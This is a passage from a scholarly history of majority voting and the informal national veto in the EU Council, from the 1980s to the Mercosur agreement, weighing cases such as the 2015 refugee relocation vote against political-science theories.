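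The British case fits the first half of the theory. There was little sign of a domestic revolt over the farm prices, which the government found largely acceptable and applied at once. The anger that followed the vote was mostly about the loss of the veto. But in the same exchange in which Walker promised to implement the prices, he assured an MP that Britain would in no circumstances accept or implement a fisheries policy adopted by majority vote. If the other governments were trying to work out where Britain might refuse to comply, they judged correctly that it would not be over farm prices.

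The Belgian Presidency's behaviour is harder to explain this way. It dropped a vote on 11 May and called one on 18 May, although Britain was making the same claim about the same package. In between, the budget talks had gone badly. It seems more likely that the Presidency lost patience, or finally found that it had the 45 votes it needed, than that it reassessed British politics. Belgium also believed that the Council should vote wherever the treaty allowed it. By Kleine's own logic, a refusal from a chair with that belief is much weaker evidence about a claim than an acceptance, because the chair would be inclined to refuse good claims as well as bad ones.

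In 1985 the filter failed altogether. The Italian Presidency called a vote despite the German claim, and five other governments overrode its judgement by not taking part. Jopling's stated reason was that Germany had declared a very important interest. He did not mention German farm politics, and under the British doctrine he did not need to, because each government judged for itself what was vital. The pressure on the German government may well have been real, since it had opposed the veto for almost twenty years and a minister does not give up such a position without good reason. The other governments may therefore have saved a state in real difficulty from being outvoted, as Kleine would expect, but they did so without the Presidency's help.

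One contrary case does not refute a theory that gives the Presidency this authority only in certain circumstances, but those circumstances have to be specified beforehand, or any failure could be explained away. The theory would be seriously weakened if Presidencies generally decided whether to call a vote by how many votes they could muster or by their own stake in the policy, rather than by the pressure on the claimant. It would also be weakened if governments regularly honoured claims that nobody in the claimant's country cared about, or outvoted governments that then could not apply the decision. The unwritten understanding is vague enough to make abuse tempting. In *Taming of the shrews*, Kleine and Schramm (2025) study this problem in the European Council, where the heads of government meet, and examine when governments enforce its informal norms.

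These two votes are also unrepresentative. They are well documented because a Presidency rejected a claim and openly called a vote. When a Presidency believed a claim, it quietly moved on to the next item, as Kleine would expect with genuine claims. That left no vote to argue about in Parliament and often no record of the claim. A better test would start from the meetings at which the chair dropped a vote, and compare what the objecting minister said there with what was happening in his own country.

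## Majority voting returns with written safeguards, 1985–2009

On 12 June 1985 the Italian Presidency called a vote on cereal prices, which failed because six governments refused to take part. Less than three weeks later, at a summit in Milan, the Presidency called another vote, and the heads of government decided by seven to three to hold a conference on changing the treaty. The conference produced the Single European Act, which moved most of the laws needed for a single market to qualified majority voting. Governments began to vote more often but did not renounce the Luxembourg veto, and over the next two decades they wrote several narrower protections into law.

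### Why governments wanted votes again

Members had abolished customs duties on trade with one another, but differing national rules on products, services and professions still divided the common market. In 1985 the Commission published a programme of 282 measures to remove these barriers by the end of 1992. In *The Inclusiveness of European Decision Rules*, König and Bräuninger (1998) give two reasons for the return to majority voting, this programme and enlargement to the south. Greece had joined in 1981, Spain and Portugal were to join in 1986, and the members' economies now differed more widely. Under unanimity, any one of twelve governments could have held up any of the measures.

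König and Bräuninger describe the choice of a voting rule as a trade-off between how easily decisions pass and how often each government is on the winning side. If four governments each vote yes or no at random, there are 16 possible combinations of votes. Under unanimity, only one of them adopts the proposal, and every government has voted for it. If three votes are enough, five combinations adopt it, and each government has voted yes in four of those five. Decisions become five times as likely, but each government is outvoted on one in five of those that pass. Real governments do not vote at random, but one that wants many new laws has good reason to accept losing on a few.

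Britain also wanted to be able to outvote others on ordinary business while keeping protection for its own most important interests. In February 1985 Sir Anthony Meyer, a Conservative MP, complained that Greece and others were abusing the veto to block policies that would benefit Britain (Hansard, 1985). In June Malcolm Rifkind, the Foreign Office minister, pointed out that over 40 articles of the treaty already allowed majority votes, and said Britain would benefit if the Council used them more regularly. He kept one exception, a government's right to insist on further discussion when very important national interests were at stake (Hansard, 1985).

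Britain wanted more majority voting without a new treaty. According to Hansard, it proposed just before the Milan summit that governments vote more often, abstain more often where the treaty required unanimity, and discourage abuse of the Luxembourg Compromise. König and Bräuninger repeat another scholar's finding that, in the treaty negotiations that followed, Britain and Denmark favoured unanimity, Ireland and the southern countries preferred simple majorities, and the founding members wanted the qualified majority that prevailed. This oversimplifies the British position, because Britain objected to rewriting the rules but not to using the existing ones.

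### The vote at Milan

Bettino Craxi, the Italian prime minister, chaired the summit on 28 and 29 June 1985. Under Article 236 of the treaty, amendments needed a conference of the member states, the agreement of every government and ratification in every country. Before the conference could meet, the Council had only to give a favourable opinion. The article set no voting rule for that opinion, so the treaty's little-used default of a simple majority applied. Craxi called a vote on whether to convene the conference, and Britain, Denmark and Greece were outvoted.

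The same seven governments had outvoted Britain on farm prices in May 1982, when Denmark and Greece refused to vote. They again had 45 votes, enough for a qualified majority, though none was needed. But the three outvoted governments had less at stake at Milan, because the vote only opened negotiations and each government kept a legal veto over the outcome. All three attended the conference and signed the Act in February 1986.

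The Milan vote also set a precedent, because heads of government had normally acted by common agreement. Bourlanges (1999), in *Report on the decision-making process in the Council in an enlarged Europe*, written for the European Parliament, cited it to argue that leaders should vote as ministers do whenever they take formal decisions.

### What the Single European Act changed

The European Council (1985) settled the main points of the Single European Act at its December meeting in Luxembourg and reaffirmed the aim of a full internal market by 1992. The treaty, published in the Official Journal of the European Communities as *Single European Act* (1987), came into force on 1 July 1987. Its central provision, Article 100a, let the Council harmonise national laws for the single market by qualified majority. Most such harmonisation had previously required unanimity.

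| Subject | Qualified majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Single-market laws | Most harmonisation of national rules | Taxes, free movement of persons, employees' rights |
| Movement of capital | Further liberalisation | Any step backwards |
| Professions | Most rules on self-employed work | Changes to a country's legal principles on training and entry |
| Working conditions | Minimum standards of health and safety | Other rights of employees |
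| Research | Individual programmes | The framework programme that set overall aims and funding |
| Environment | Only matters that the Council unanimously chose | Everything else |
| Common external tariff | Changes and suspensions of duties | None |

In the 1970s, the Council had often avoided majority voting on farm tariffs by using Article 28. The change in the last row meant that this article now required only a qualified majority, so a government could no longer gain a veto by having a tariff measure moved to it.

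The division between health and safety and other employees' rights caused new disputes of the same kind. The Commission proposed limits on working time as a health and safety measure, which put them under majority voting. Britain regarded them as employment policy and went to court. In *Mr Major's Commons Statement on Qualified Majority Voting* (Major, 1994), the British prime minister called this a misuse of the article and said he had obtained assurances that the Commission would not repeat it. A list of subjects reserved for unanimity protects a government only if that government can stop others from classifying a proposal under a different heading.

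The Act also contained the first written safeguard for outvoted governments. Under Article 100a(4), once the Council had adopted a harmonised rule by majority, a government could apply its own rule if it thought this necessary. The reason had to be one of the grounds in Article 36, such as public health or public security, or protection of the environment or the workplace. The government had to notify the Commission, which would confirm the national rule after checking that it was not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised barrier to trade. The Commission or any other government could take a suspected abuse directly to the Court of Justice.

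Such a clause sometimes let a dissatisfied government exempt itself from a law, but unlike the Luxembourg veto, it did not let that government stop the others from legislating. The grounds for an exemption were written down, and someone other than the government claiming it checked them. Economic hardship was not among the grounds, so the clause would not have helped a German minister worried about grain prices.

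The Single European Act did not mention the Luxembourg Compromise. In December 1985, Rifkind told Parliament that British policy on the veto was still based on the Compromise (Hansard, 1985). Governments had extended majority voting to many subjects without agreeing whether one of them could still block a vote by invoking a vital interest.

### Who could demand a vote

Until 1987, a government with a weak claim to a vital interest and no blocking minority could avoid being outvoted as long as the Presidency did not call a vote. The Council's *Amendment of the Council's Rules of procedure* (1987), dated 20 July, changed this three weeks after the Single European Act came into force. The president could still call a vote on his own initiative, but now also had to open one if any government or the Commission asked and a majority of the Council's members agreed. The same rule appears in the Council's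 1993 rules of procedure, reproduced by CVCE.

In the Community of twelve, a majority of seven governments could force a vote. After Spain and Portugal joined, the Council had 76 votes, and a Commission proposal needed 54 to pass. The six governments with the most votes had 53 between them, so any group that could pass a proposal included at least seven governments and could also force a vote.

This removed the protection of a friendly or cautious chair, and with it part of the filtering role that Kleine's theory assigns to the Presidency. A government with enough allies could still block a proposal, which now took 23 votes. The five governments that had supported some form of the veto at Stuttgart in 1983 still had 31 votes between them. But Britain, Denmark and Greece had only 18, and Ireland's three votes were no longer enough to give them a blocking minority, so they needed France unless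 Spain, Portugal or one of the veto's opponents helped.

### The rise in votes came before the new treaty

The number of votes rose sharply in 1986, although the counts conflict. Novak, in *Qualified majority voting from the Single European Act to the present day*, reports two officials' estimates of 80 and 90 votes that year. The lower estimate comes from Jean-Louis Dewost of the Council's legal service and is about double the 40 or so votes he counted in both 1984 and 1985. He counted about 20 in 1982. König and Bräuninger cite an official answer given during 1986 that put majority decisions so far that year at 40, three times the total for 1985. Another source they cite put them above 100 by the end of the year, more than seven times the 1985 total implied by the official answer.

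On either count the increase came before the Act took effect in July 1987, so the Act's new voting rules cannot have caused it directly. In 1986 the Council was still voting under the old treaty articles, most of which had allowed majorities since the 1960s. Governments had decided to use powers they already had, possibly because they had just negotiated a treaty based on the idea that votes were normal. This is some of the better evidence that votes had been rare earlier because governments held back, as well as because of the law.

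### Did majority voting speed up decisions?

In *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, Schulz and König (2000) measured how long the Council took to decide on 5,183 proposals for binding laws that the Commission made between January 1984 and December 1994. They followed each proposal until the end of 1995, by which time the Council had decided 3,708, or 71.5 per cent. About four-fifths of the 5,183 proposals were open to majority voting. The median wait was 156 days.

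They also used survival analysis to estimate that proposals requiring unanimity took more than 4.8 times as long as those open to majority voting, after adjusting for the policy area, the type of law, the year and the European Parliament's role. A 1984 proposal on VAT exemptions took 3,626 days, nearly ten years.

Golub's early work did not adjust for policy area. This model does so only roughly, by separating agriculture, trade, the internal market and a group of common rules from everything else. Proposals that required unanimity may still have been more sensitive than others in the same category.

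The estimates also suggest that the Act saved little time on the laws it was meant to help. Majority voting sped up decisions on single-market proposals, but the Act also introduced a second reading in the European Parliament for them. Schulz and König found that giving the Parliament a formal role made a proposal take almost four times as long. If the two effects are multiplied, as their model implies, a proposal that moved from unanimity without such a role to majority voting with one would take only about a fifth less time.

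The Council as a whole became slower. The median wait was about 110 days for proposals made from 1984 to 1988 and 392 days for those made in 1993. Golub studied only directives and concluded that the treaty reforms had hampered the legislative process. König replied in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making* (2008) that directives were a poor sample. Between July 1987 and October 1993, ministers had to discuss 362 regulations but only 129 directives, and the rest passed without debate. He also conceded that variables for a time period cannot show which events in that period changed the Council's speed.

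There is strong evidence that proposals decided by majority vote moved faster than those requiring unanimity in this decade. It is much harder to credit the Act itself, because the data begin only three years before it took effect. Schulz and König state that the Act "effectively abolished" the Luxembourg Compromise, but they do not test this claim. Ministers were still relying on the compromise after the Act was signed.

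### Counting votes without casting them

Open dissent remained uncommon. Novak examined the Council's minutes for 1988 and found about 320 acts that the Council could have adopted by majority. Governments voted against or abstained on 34 of them. In another dozen cases the minutes mention a qualified majority without naming the opponents, which brings the contested share to about 14 per cent. In 2008 the share was 15 per cent, or 30 acts out of 200. Over the whole period from the mid-1980s, it averaged less than a quarter.

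Novak's interviews with about sixty people who worked in or with the Council suggest that negotiators constantly worked out whether opponents had a blocking minority, and that the Presidency usually proposed adoption once it believed they did not. The losers then tended to join the majority, because they had nothing to gain from a recorded defeat, would soon need favours from the same colleagues, and did not want to explain a failure to journalists at home. As a result, the minutes could give the impression that ministers had gone back to seeking everyone's consent.

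Council presidencies learned to get texts adopted without a vote. Asking who opposed a text might have encouraged others to object, so the chair would instead announce that it intended to send the text to ministers for approval without debate. Governments in the minority understood that the text had enough support to pass and kept quiet. According to an ambassador whom Novak cites, only about forty of some 260 single-market directives led to a vote.

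The prospect of a vote changed what an objection could achieve. Under the consensus practice of the 1970s, an isolated government could keep the Council talking. By the late 1980s, it could usually obtain a small concession before the Presidency moved on. The change was rather abrupt at first. One official described the early use of votes as a "procedural guillotine", and Presidencies became more tactful once they found that humiliated ministers took revenge in later negotiations.

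Silence could also hide the lack of a qualified majority. Before the Council began publishing votes in 1993, Presidencies sometimes declared that a pay rise for European officials had a qualified majority when it did not. Several delegations had instructions to oppose the rise but feared a strike by the Council's staff, so they said nothing and told their capitals that the others had outvoted them. The minutes therefore understate dissent and are a poor guide to what governments wanted.

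Novak's interviewees said the Presidency would depart from its normal practice and hold back when a large state refused to be in the minority or when a text threatened a state's vital interest. So the informal veto survived the Act, but as an exception that depended on a government's size or the strength of its case.

### The claims by Greece and France

Greece claimed a vital interest in 1988 in a dispute over farm prices. The Community set these prices in a common unit and converted them into national money at special "green" exchange rates. Devaluing the green drachma raised the prices paid to Greek farmers, and Greece wanted a larger devaluation than the other governments were offering. Its interest related directly to the decision under discussion, so the claim met the condition that France and Ireland had recorded at Stuttgart. It is hard to tell how much the formal claim added to the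 ordinary bargaining over that year's prices.

The French case was far more important. In November 1992 the Commission's negotiators reached a farm trade agreement with the United States at Blair House in Washington. It was meant to unblock the Uruguay Round of world trade negotiations, then in its seventh year, and would have cut the volume of subsidised farm exports by 21 per cent over six years. The French government said it would invoke the Luxembourg Compromise if the other member states tried to approve the agreement by majority vote. Édouard Balladur's government, which took office in March 1993, kept up the threat.

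France had 10 of the 76 votes and needed 13 more to block, most of which Germany could have supplied. German exporters wanted a world trade agreement, but the German government did not want to isolate France. In September 1993 the ministers sent the Commission back to Washington to seek changes, and in December the United States agreed to let the cuts in exports start more gradually. The total cut stayed the same, but France accepted the result, and the Council approved the wider trade package without a vote against it.

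France never formally invoked the Luxembourg Compromise. It obtained a renegotiation by threatening to do so, which makes this stronger evidence for the informal veto than a count of invocations would suggest. But France's leverage may also have come from the Uruguay Round's coverage of services and intellectual property, which several governments maintained the Community could not approve by majority. If they were right, France could legally veto the package containing the farm terms, and its partners had to satisfy it whatever they thought of the Compromise.

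### Ioannina, 1994: a right to delay

The next dispute was over the size of the blocking minority. Austria, Finland, Norway and Sweden were due to join the European Union in January 1995, which would bring the total number of votes in the Council to 90. Most governments wanted to raise the blocking minority from 23 votes to 27, which would keep it at about 30 per cent of the total. Britain and Spain wanted to keep it at 23.

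John Hume, a Northern Irish MP, asked Major what had changed, since the proportion was the same. Major replied that a blocking minority had once represented 30 per cent of the population and would now have to represent over 40 per cent. Small states had more votes than their populations warranted, and each enlargement brought in more of them. Major also admitted that Britain would sometimes prefer a higher blocking threshold, because it made reform of the farm policy harder to block.

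The foreign ministers agreed on a compromise in the Greek city of Ioannina in March 1994. The blocking minority would be 27 votes, but a group with fewer votes would have the right to further negotiation. The text is in the *Council Decision of 29 March 1994 concerning the taking of decisions* (Council of the European Union, 1994).

- **Who could use it:** governments with a total of 23 to 26 votes, so no single state could do so.
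- **On what grounds:** any. They had only to indicate that they intended to oppose the decision.
- **What happened next:** the Council had to do all in its power to find a solution that at least 68 votes would support, "within a reasonable time" and without breaking legal deadlines.

With 68 votes in favour, no more than 22 could be against, as if the old blocking minority still applied. Britain, Germany and Denmark, for example, had 23 votes between them. They could have blocked a proposal in the Community of twelve, but in the enlarged Union they could only ask for more talks. If the talks failed, 64 votes would be enough to adopt it.

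CVCE's *Le nouveau « compromis de Luxembourg »* explains that the Greek Presidency had proposed only a declaration, but Britain and Spain wanted legally binding guarantees and obtained a formal Council decision. Major therefore told MPs that the Court of Justice could enforce it. This distinguished it from the 1966 text, which no court could apply.

However, the decision used the same phrase, "reasonable time", and it raised the same argument. Major stressed that the Council's obligation had no time limit. John Smith, the leader of the opposition, asked whether a simple majority could end the delay. His point was strong, because the decision preserved the Council's rules of procedure, under which a majority of members could demand a vote. Any group with the 64 votes needed to pass a proposal would have included at least nine of the sixteen states, enough to demand a vote. Major answered that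 Britain would go to court if the others tried to force a vote, and could also fall back on the Luxembourg Compromise.

Norwegian voters then rejected membership, so the Council adjusted the figures to 87 votes in total and 26 to block. European Voice (1995) reported that governments first invoked the Ioannina decision in October 1995, in the Agriculture Council. That was over a year and a half after its adoption, a long time for a concession that had nearly held up an enlargement. The decision's main use was probably political, since it let Major accept a figure he had opposed the week before.

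### Single-state clauses in the Amsterdam and Lisbon treaties

The Treaty of Amsterdam, in force from May 1999, put a veto for individual governments into law. Foreign policy still required unanimity in principle, but ministers could now decide by qualified majority when carrying out a strategy or action that governments had already agreed unanimously. In exchange, each government could prevent such a vote by citing reasons of national policy. The Treaty of Lisbon, in force from December 2009, revised this clause and added emergency brakes in two areas that it moved to majority voting.

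| Clause | Grounds that one government must give | Who reviews them | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, foreign policy | "Important and stated reasons of national policy" | Nobody | No vote. A qualified majority may send the matter to the heads of government, who decide unanimously |
| Lisbon, foreign policy | "Vital and stated reasons of national policy" | Nobody, but the Union's foreign policy chief looks for a solution the state can accept | If that fails, the same as under Amsterdam |
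| Lisbon, social security for migrant workers | Harm to important aspects of its social security system, such as cost, or to the system's financial balance | The heads of government discuss the objection | The law is suspended. It lapses unless they send it back to ministers within four months |
| Lisbon, criminal law | Harm to fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system | The heads of government discuss the objection | The law is suspended. If they still disagree after four months, nine or more states may go ahead without the others |

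The foreign policy clause comes close to what France had demanded in January 1966. If one government decides that its reasons for objecting are good enough, the vote does not take place. The Court of Justice has almost no authority over foreign policy, so it cannot review those reasons. The heads of government can take up the matter, but the objecting government is represented among them and can block the decision again.

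The clause is more restrictive than it looks. It applies only where governments have already agreed on the policy unanimously, so a state can use it only to oppose how the others carry out a decision it accepted. It therefore covers almost nothing but implementing measures, which France had argued in 1982 were outside the Luxembourg Compromise. A government must also state its reasons, as Greece had proposed at Stuttgart for the informal veto, though weak reasons would be embarrassing rather than legally invalid.

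The Lisbon Treaty raised the standard for using the clause from "important" reasons to "vital" ones, whereas the ministers of 1966 had softened "vital" to "very important". Since nobody judges a government's reasons, the stricter wording can discourage it from using the clause but cannot prevent it from doing so.

The emergency brakes apply on narrower grounds than the Luxembourg Compromise, and deadlock favours the objecting state. The brake on social security for migrant workers made it easier for governments to give up the unanimity required since 1957. The heads of government normally act by consensus, so the objecting state can prevent them from sending the proposal back to the Council, and the proposal lapses if they do nothing for four months. Deadlock did not protect Germany in 1985, when the Commission cut cereal prices after the Council failed to decide.

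A deadlock in criminal law favours the states that want to act, because an objecting government can keep the law out of its own courts but cannot stop nine others from adopting it among themselves. This makes the brake less useful as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes.

### Today's majority rule

By the time Lisbon took effect, vote weights had become complicated. An earlier treaty, signed at Nice in 2001, had added a check on population, and CVCE explains that it applied only if a government asked for confirmation that the majority represented 62 per cent of the Union's people. Lisbon abolished the weights. EU Monitor's *European Council decides by qualified majority* gives the two conditions that replaced them, which also apply when ministers act on a Commission proposal:

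- at least 55 per cent of the states, which in a Union of 27 means 15;
- states with at least 65 per cent of the Union's population.

A proposal must meet both the condition on the number of states and the condition on population. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 29 September 2014 amending the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2014), the population condition applied from 1 November 2014, but any government could ask for a vote under the old weights until 31 March 2017. If the proposal does not come from the Commission or the foreign policy chief, the first condition rises to 72 per cent of states, or 20 of 27. This higher threshold protects small states, as the four-state condition of 1957 did.

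Thirteen states can always block a proposal, because they leave only 14 in favour. A smaller group can block one if it includes at least four states and represents more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The Lisbon Treaty added the four-state minimum so that the three largest countries could not block proposals on their own.

A successor to the Ioannina decision gives groups of states that fall short of a blocking minority the right to ask for a delay. Since April 2017, a group has needed 55 per cent of either the number of states or the share of population required to block. That means either eight states (55 per cent of 13 is 7.15, rounded up) or states with 19.25 per cent of the population (55 per cent of 35 per cent).

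| Opponents | States | Population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1 | 19% (just under 19.25%) | Passes, with no right to delay |
| Germany and Austria | 2 | 21% | Passes, but they can ask for delay |
| The eight least populous states | 8 | 3% | Passes, but they can ask for delay |
| Germany, France and Italy | 3 | 47% | Passes, but they can ask for delay |
| Germany, France, Italy and Luxembourg | 4 | 47% | Fails |
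| Any thirteen states | 13 | Any | Fails |

Luxembourg's vote could not affect the outcome of majority votes on Commission proposals in the Community of six, but Luxembourg can now be the fourth state needed to complete a blocking minority. No state, not even Germany, can block a majority vote or demand a delay alone.

Governments that ask for delay need not give a reason. The Council must then discuss the matter and do all it can, within a reasonable time and any legal deadline, to meet their concerns. Governments made this right hard to remove by adding a protocol to the Lisbon treaty, which requires the heads of government to deliberate by consensus before the Council considers any change to it. But the right remains weak, because under a 1987 rule that still applies, fourteen of the 27 governments can require the Presidency to open a vote. Any majority large enough to pass a proposal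 contains at least fifteen governments, so it can also force a vote.

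## Informal veto claims and outvoted governments, 1999–2026

The Lisbon Treaty gave governments several written ways to delay or stop a majority decision, but it did not mention the Luxembourg Compromise. Governments never formally created or ended the informal veto that grew out of the compromise, so whether it still exists has to be judged from how they behave when one of them is about to be outvoted.

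### Dead or dormant

In "The Life and Death of the Luxembourg Compromise" (1993), Anthony Teasdale linked the compromise's end to the acceptance of majority voting after the Single European Act. Rudolf Streinz, a German law professor who had published a book on the compromise in 1984, wrote in 2016 that the right to delay and the emergency brakes had made it obsolete. Van Middelaar names another successor, the European Council, where heads of government usually set the Union's direction by consensus. He argues that "the world of De Gaulle is no more" and that every member had accepted since 1987 that others could outvote it on some important issues.

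The 2017 editorial *Not dead yet*, by Jan-Herman Reestman and Thomas Beukers, disagrees. It accepts that majority voting is now normal but argues that the pledge of mutual support survives among a few governments. It puts France and Britain at the centre of this group and also names Denmark, Ireland, Spain and Greece.

The two sides could both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Van Middelaar asks whether governments in general now accept being outvoted, and Reestman and Beukers ask whether a handful would still help one another avoid it. Outsiders cannot tell a pledge that has gone unused for years from one that has lapsed, so the useful evidence comes from occasions when a government wanted help.

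### Three disputes, 1999–2005

In 1999 Britain blocked a directive on artists' resale rights, which would have given artists and their heirs a share of the price whenever a dealer or auction house resold their work. Britain feared that sellers would move from London to New York or Switzerland. Reestman and Beukers count this as a success for the veto, but it was temporary. The Union adopted the directive in 2001, with a cap on the payments and a long transition period for the work of dead artists. Britain had gained time and a better text, roughly what all six governments promised in 1966, but not the permanent block that France had wanted.

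Spain opposed an air safety directive in the same year, with French and British support. It needed both allies because blocking took 26 of the 87 votes in the Union of fifteen. Spain had eight votes and France and Britain had ten each, so the three together had 28, but Spain and one ally would have had only 18. Reestman and Beukers imply that France and Britain had no serious objection of their own. If so, this is the best example they give of the pledge in practice.

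Their third case, Poland's opposition to the 2005 sugar market reform, is weaker. Poland had joined the Union only in 2004. The Commission had proposed cutting the guaranteed price by 39 per cent, and in November 2005 the ministers settled on 36 per cent, phased in over four years. Poland did not stop the reform, and other sugar-growing countries also wanted a gentler cut, so it is hard to say how much Polish resistance achieved.

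These disputes are hard to reconcile with the view that the veto ended in 1987. They do not affect Streinz's argument, because they all came before the Lisbon Treaty introduced the emergency brakes.

### Juncker's nomination, 2014

In June 2014 the heads of government were about to nominate Jean-Claude Juncker, a former prime minister of Luxembourg, as president of the Commission. The treaty let them do so by qualified majority. David Cameron, the British prime minister, strongly opposed him. Once Cameron realised he would lose, he quietly explored whether a claim of vital interest could stop the nomination.

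François Hollande, the French president, answered publicly on 26 June that the appointment was "not a choice which, for a country, determines its future". He added that a choice that did would justify the veto inherited from the Luxembourg Compromise. The leaders nominated Juncker the next day, with only Britain and Hungary against.

Reestman and Beukers take Hollande's answer as confirmation that the pledge still existed, since he said that the case did not qualify, not that the veto had gone. That is a fair reading of his words, but a refusal on narrow grounds is easy to give and is almost no evidence of whether France would have helped in a better case. Hollande's test was also much stricter than the "very important interests" of 1966. In 1985 France helped Germany to block a 1.8 per cent cut in cereal prices, which would have failed his test because it did not determine Germany's future.

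### The German court's reference, 2016

The veto next came up in June 2016, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave its final decision in the Gauweiler case, which concerned a European Central Bank plan to buy the bonds of euro countries. The judges said that the German government and parliament must act if a European institution exceeds its powers or intrudes on the core of the German constitution, and they listed an appeal to the Luxembourg Compromise as one option.

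Germany had opposed the informal veto on principle for fifty years, apart from its own claim in 1985. Matthias Ruffert, another German law professor, called the compromise a "eurosceptic fossil" and thought the judges should have kept the idea for their coffee break. Reestman and Beukers take the passage more seriously, and argue that the court must have had the French reading in mind, because longer negotiations would not help if the German constitution forbids the measure.

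The judgment shows that senior German judges thought such a claim was available, but not that other governments would honour it. Reestman and Beukers doubt that Germany would need to mention the Luxembourg Compromise. It could simply warn that its own court would not let it carry out the decision, and the other governments would have to consider whether outvoting Germany was worthwhile.

### Brexit and the arithmetic of the pledge

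Reestman and Beukers wrote shortly after the British voted to leave the Union and left open what this would mean for the pledge. Judging by population, Britain's departure seems to have mattered a good deal. In 2016 the six governments they name represented about 39 per cent of the Union's people, more than the 35 per cent needed to block. Without Britain, the other five represent about 31 per cent.

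France, Spain, Greece, Denmark and Ireland can therefore no longer protect one another without outside help. They could still protect a mid-sized outsider such as Poland, whose 8 per cent would take them past the threshold, but nothing suggests that they have promised to. The departure also removed the government that had most consistently honoured other countries' claims.

### The refugee relocation vote of September 2015

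More than a million people reached Europe by sea in 2015, most of them landing in Greece and Italy. The Union planned to move 160,000 asylum seekers from those two countries to other member states. The first 40,000 places were voluntary, but the Commission proposed compulsory shares for each country to cover the other 120,000.

Hungary and Slovakia tried to have the matter referred to the heads of government, who normally decide by consensus. Robert Fico, the Slovak prime minister, said a summit should decide anything as serious as how many people a country must accept. The interior ministers voted anyway on 22 September. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against the scheme, and Finland abstained. Poland voted in favour, although it had joined the Czechs, Hungarians and Slovaks in rejecting quotas earlier that month.

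The four opponents represented only about a tenth of the population of the states taking part, so they would have lost even with Poland on their side. None of them invoked the Luxembourg Compromise. Reestman and Beukers suggest that the idea was foreign to governments that had joined the Union long after its heyday. A simpler explanation is that other governments were unlikely to support such a claim. Britain, Denmark and Ireland had opt-outs from this area of law and did not vote. Greece stood to benefit from the scheme, and France and Spain supported it.

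After the vote, Jean Asselborn, the Luxembourg minister who chaired the meeting, said he was sure the losing side would carry out the decision. Fico swore that he would not apply compulsory quotas as long as he was in office. The Czech interior minister predicted on Twitter that everyone would soon see "the emperor has no clothes". Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, called a referendum on the quotas for October 2016, but too few people voted for the result to be valid.

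The scheme ended in September 2017. About 35,000 people had moved under it once the last transfers were complete. The Commission's counts show an uneven record among the states that had resisted it at some point.

| State | Vote in September 2015 | People taken in |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Against | None |
| Slovakia | Against | 16 |
| Czech Republic | Against | 12 |
| Romania | Against | About 700 |
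| Finland | Abstained | Nearly 2,000 |
| Poland | For | None |

### What the Court ruled

Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in the Court of Justice and lost in September 2017. They argued, among other things, that the heads of government had agreed at a June 2015 summit to distribute refugees by consensus, so the ministers should not have voted. The Court held that the treaty allowed a qualified majority and that a summit could not change this rule to unanimity in its conclusions. By the same reasoning, the six foreign ministers could not have changed a treaty's voting rule this way in 1966.

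The Commission then sued the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland for refusing to take part in the scheme. In April 2020 the Court found that all three had broken their obligations, and that they could not rely on general worries about public order or on their own opinion that the scheme did not work. The scheme had ended two and a half years earlier, so they had nothing left to carry out. The Court imposed no fine.

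### Can the Union outvote a determined member?

Reestman and Beukers argue from this episode that, in general, a decision needs more than legality to be effective. People may put up with an unwelcome decision from an institution they feel represents them, and if they do not, the authorities can enforce it through courts and police. The Union is weak in both representation and enforcement. Few voters feel that its institutions represent them, so it relies on national politicians to defend its decisions at home. It also relies on national officials to carry them out. The Court can order a government to comply and the Union can seek fines, but if the government is stubborn enough, "the road ends there".

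They argue that a majority should therefore hold back when a government is truly unable or unwilling to carry out a decision, because a failed decision damages the authority of everyone who voted for it. On this view, the Luxembourg veto is only the most extreme form of a caution that all governments share. Charles Michel, the Belgian prime minister, seemed to have reached the same conclusion by September 2016. He said after a summit that leaders now understood they could not impose a decision on a colleague who was unable to defend it in parliament. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, appeared to back away from compulsory quotas at the same time.

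The euro crisis is their other example. Governments set up the large rescue funds for indebted countries outside the Union's legal framework. Existing EU law might have allowed a fund, but the Union lacked the authority to make national taxpayers guarantee such large sums. The permanent fund needed a treaty that each country ratified under its own procedures.

The relocation scheme is weaker evidence for the argument than it first seems. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic defied the majority, but their combined share was only about 5,000 places, while the scheme fell short by some 125,000, so most of the failure must have had other causes. Many governments that had voted for relocation took far fewer people than they were supposed to, and the centres for registering arrivals in Greece and Italy did not work as planned, as Reestman and Beukers acknowledge.

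A state's vote also did not reliably predict its behaviour. Romania voted against the scheme but took in several hundred people, while Poland voted for it and took in nobody, because a government hostile to the scheme came to power two months later. A Luxembourg veto would not have prevented Poland's later refusal, since the Polish government had no objection to raise in September 2015.

The argument is stronger in a narrower form, which is that outvoting a state is more dangerous the more a decision needs that state's active help. A majority cannot make a government do something that only that government can do. Housing refugees in Slovakia, for example, requires Slovak officials, and no other country can provide them. By contrast, the Commission could impose the 1985 cereal price cut without Germany's agreement.

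Governments seem to have learned this lesson without giving up majority voting on migration. In 2024 the Council adopted a new set of asylum laws over Polish and Hungarian opposition. The laws let each government choose between taking people in, paying money and giving other kinds of help, instead of imposing quotas. A reluctant government could therefore comply in a way it might be able to defend at home.

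Fines have also proved somewhat stronger than Reestman and Beukers expected in 2017. In June 2024, in a separate case about Hungary's treatment of asylum seekers, the Court ordered the country to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each day it failed to comply. Hungary refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Hungary's EU funds. The Union can therefore collect a fine from an unwilling member that receives enough from the common budget, but taking the money does not make the member change its policy.

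### How the Mercosur agreement came under majority voting

The trade agreement with Mercosur was a new test of the informal veto, and it concerned agriculture, the subject that had caused the crisis of 1965. The Union had been negotiating since 1999 with Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, all members of the South American trading bloc. The agreement would remove most tariffs on both sides. It would also let 99,000 tonnes of beef and 180,000 tonnes of poultry into the Union each year on favourable terms, and French farmers were furious.

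France at first appeared to have a legal veto over the Mercosur agreement. According to the Sénat's *Compte rendu intégral* (2025), the record of a debate in the French upper house on 16 December, the Council told the Commission in 1999 to negotiate an association agreement, a type of treaty that ministers must approve unanimously. The same record shows that in 2018 ministers confirmed the agreement would stay "mixed", meaning that every member state would also have to ratify it.

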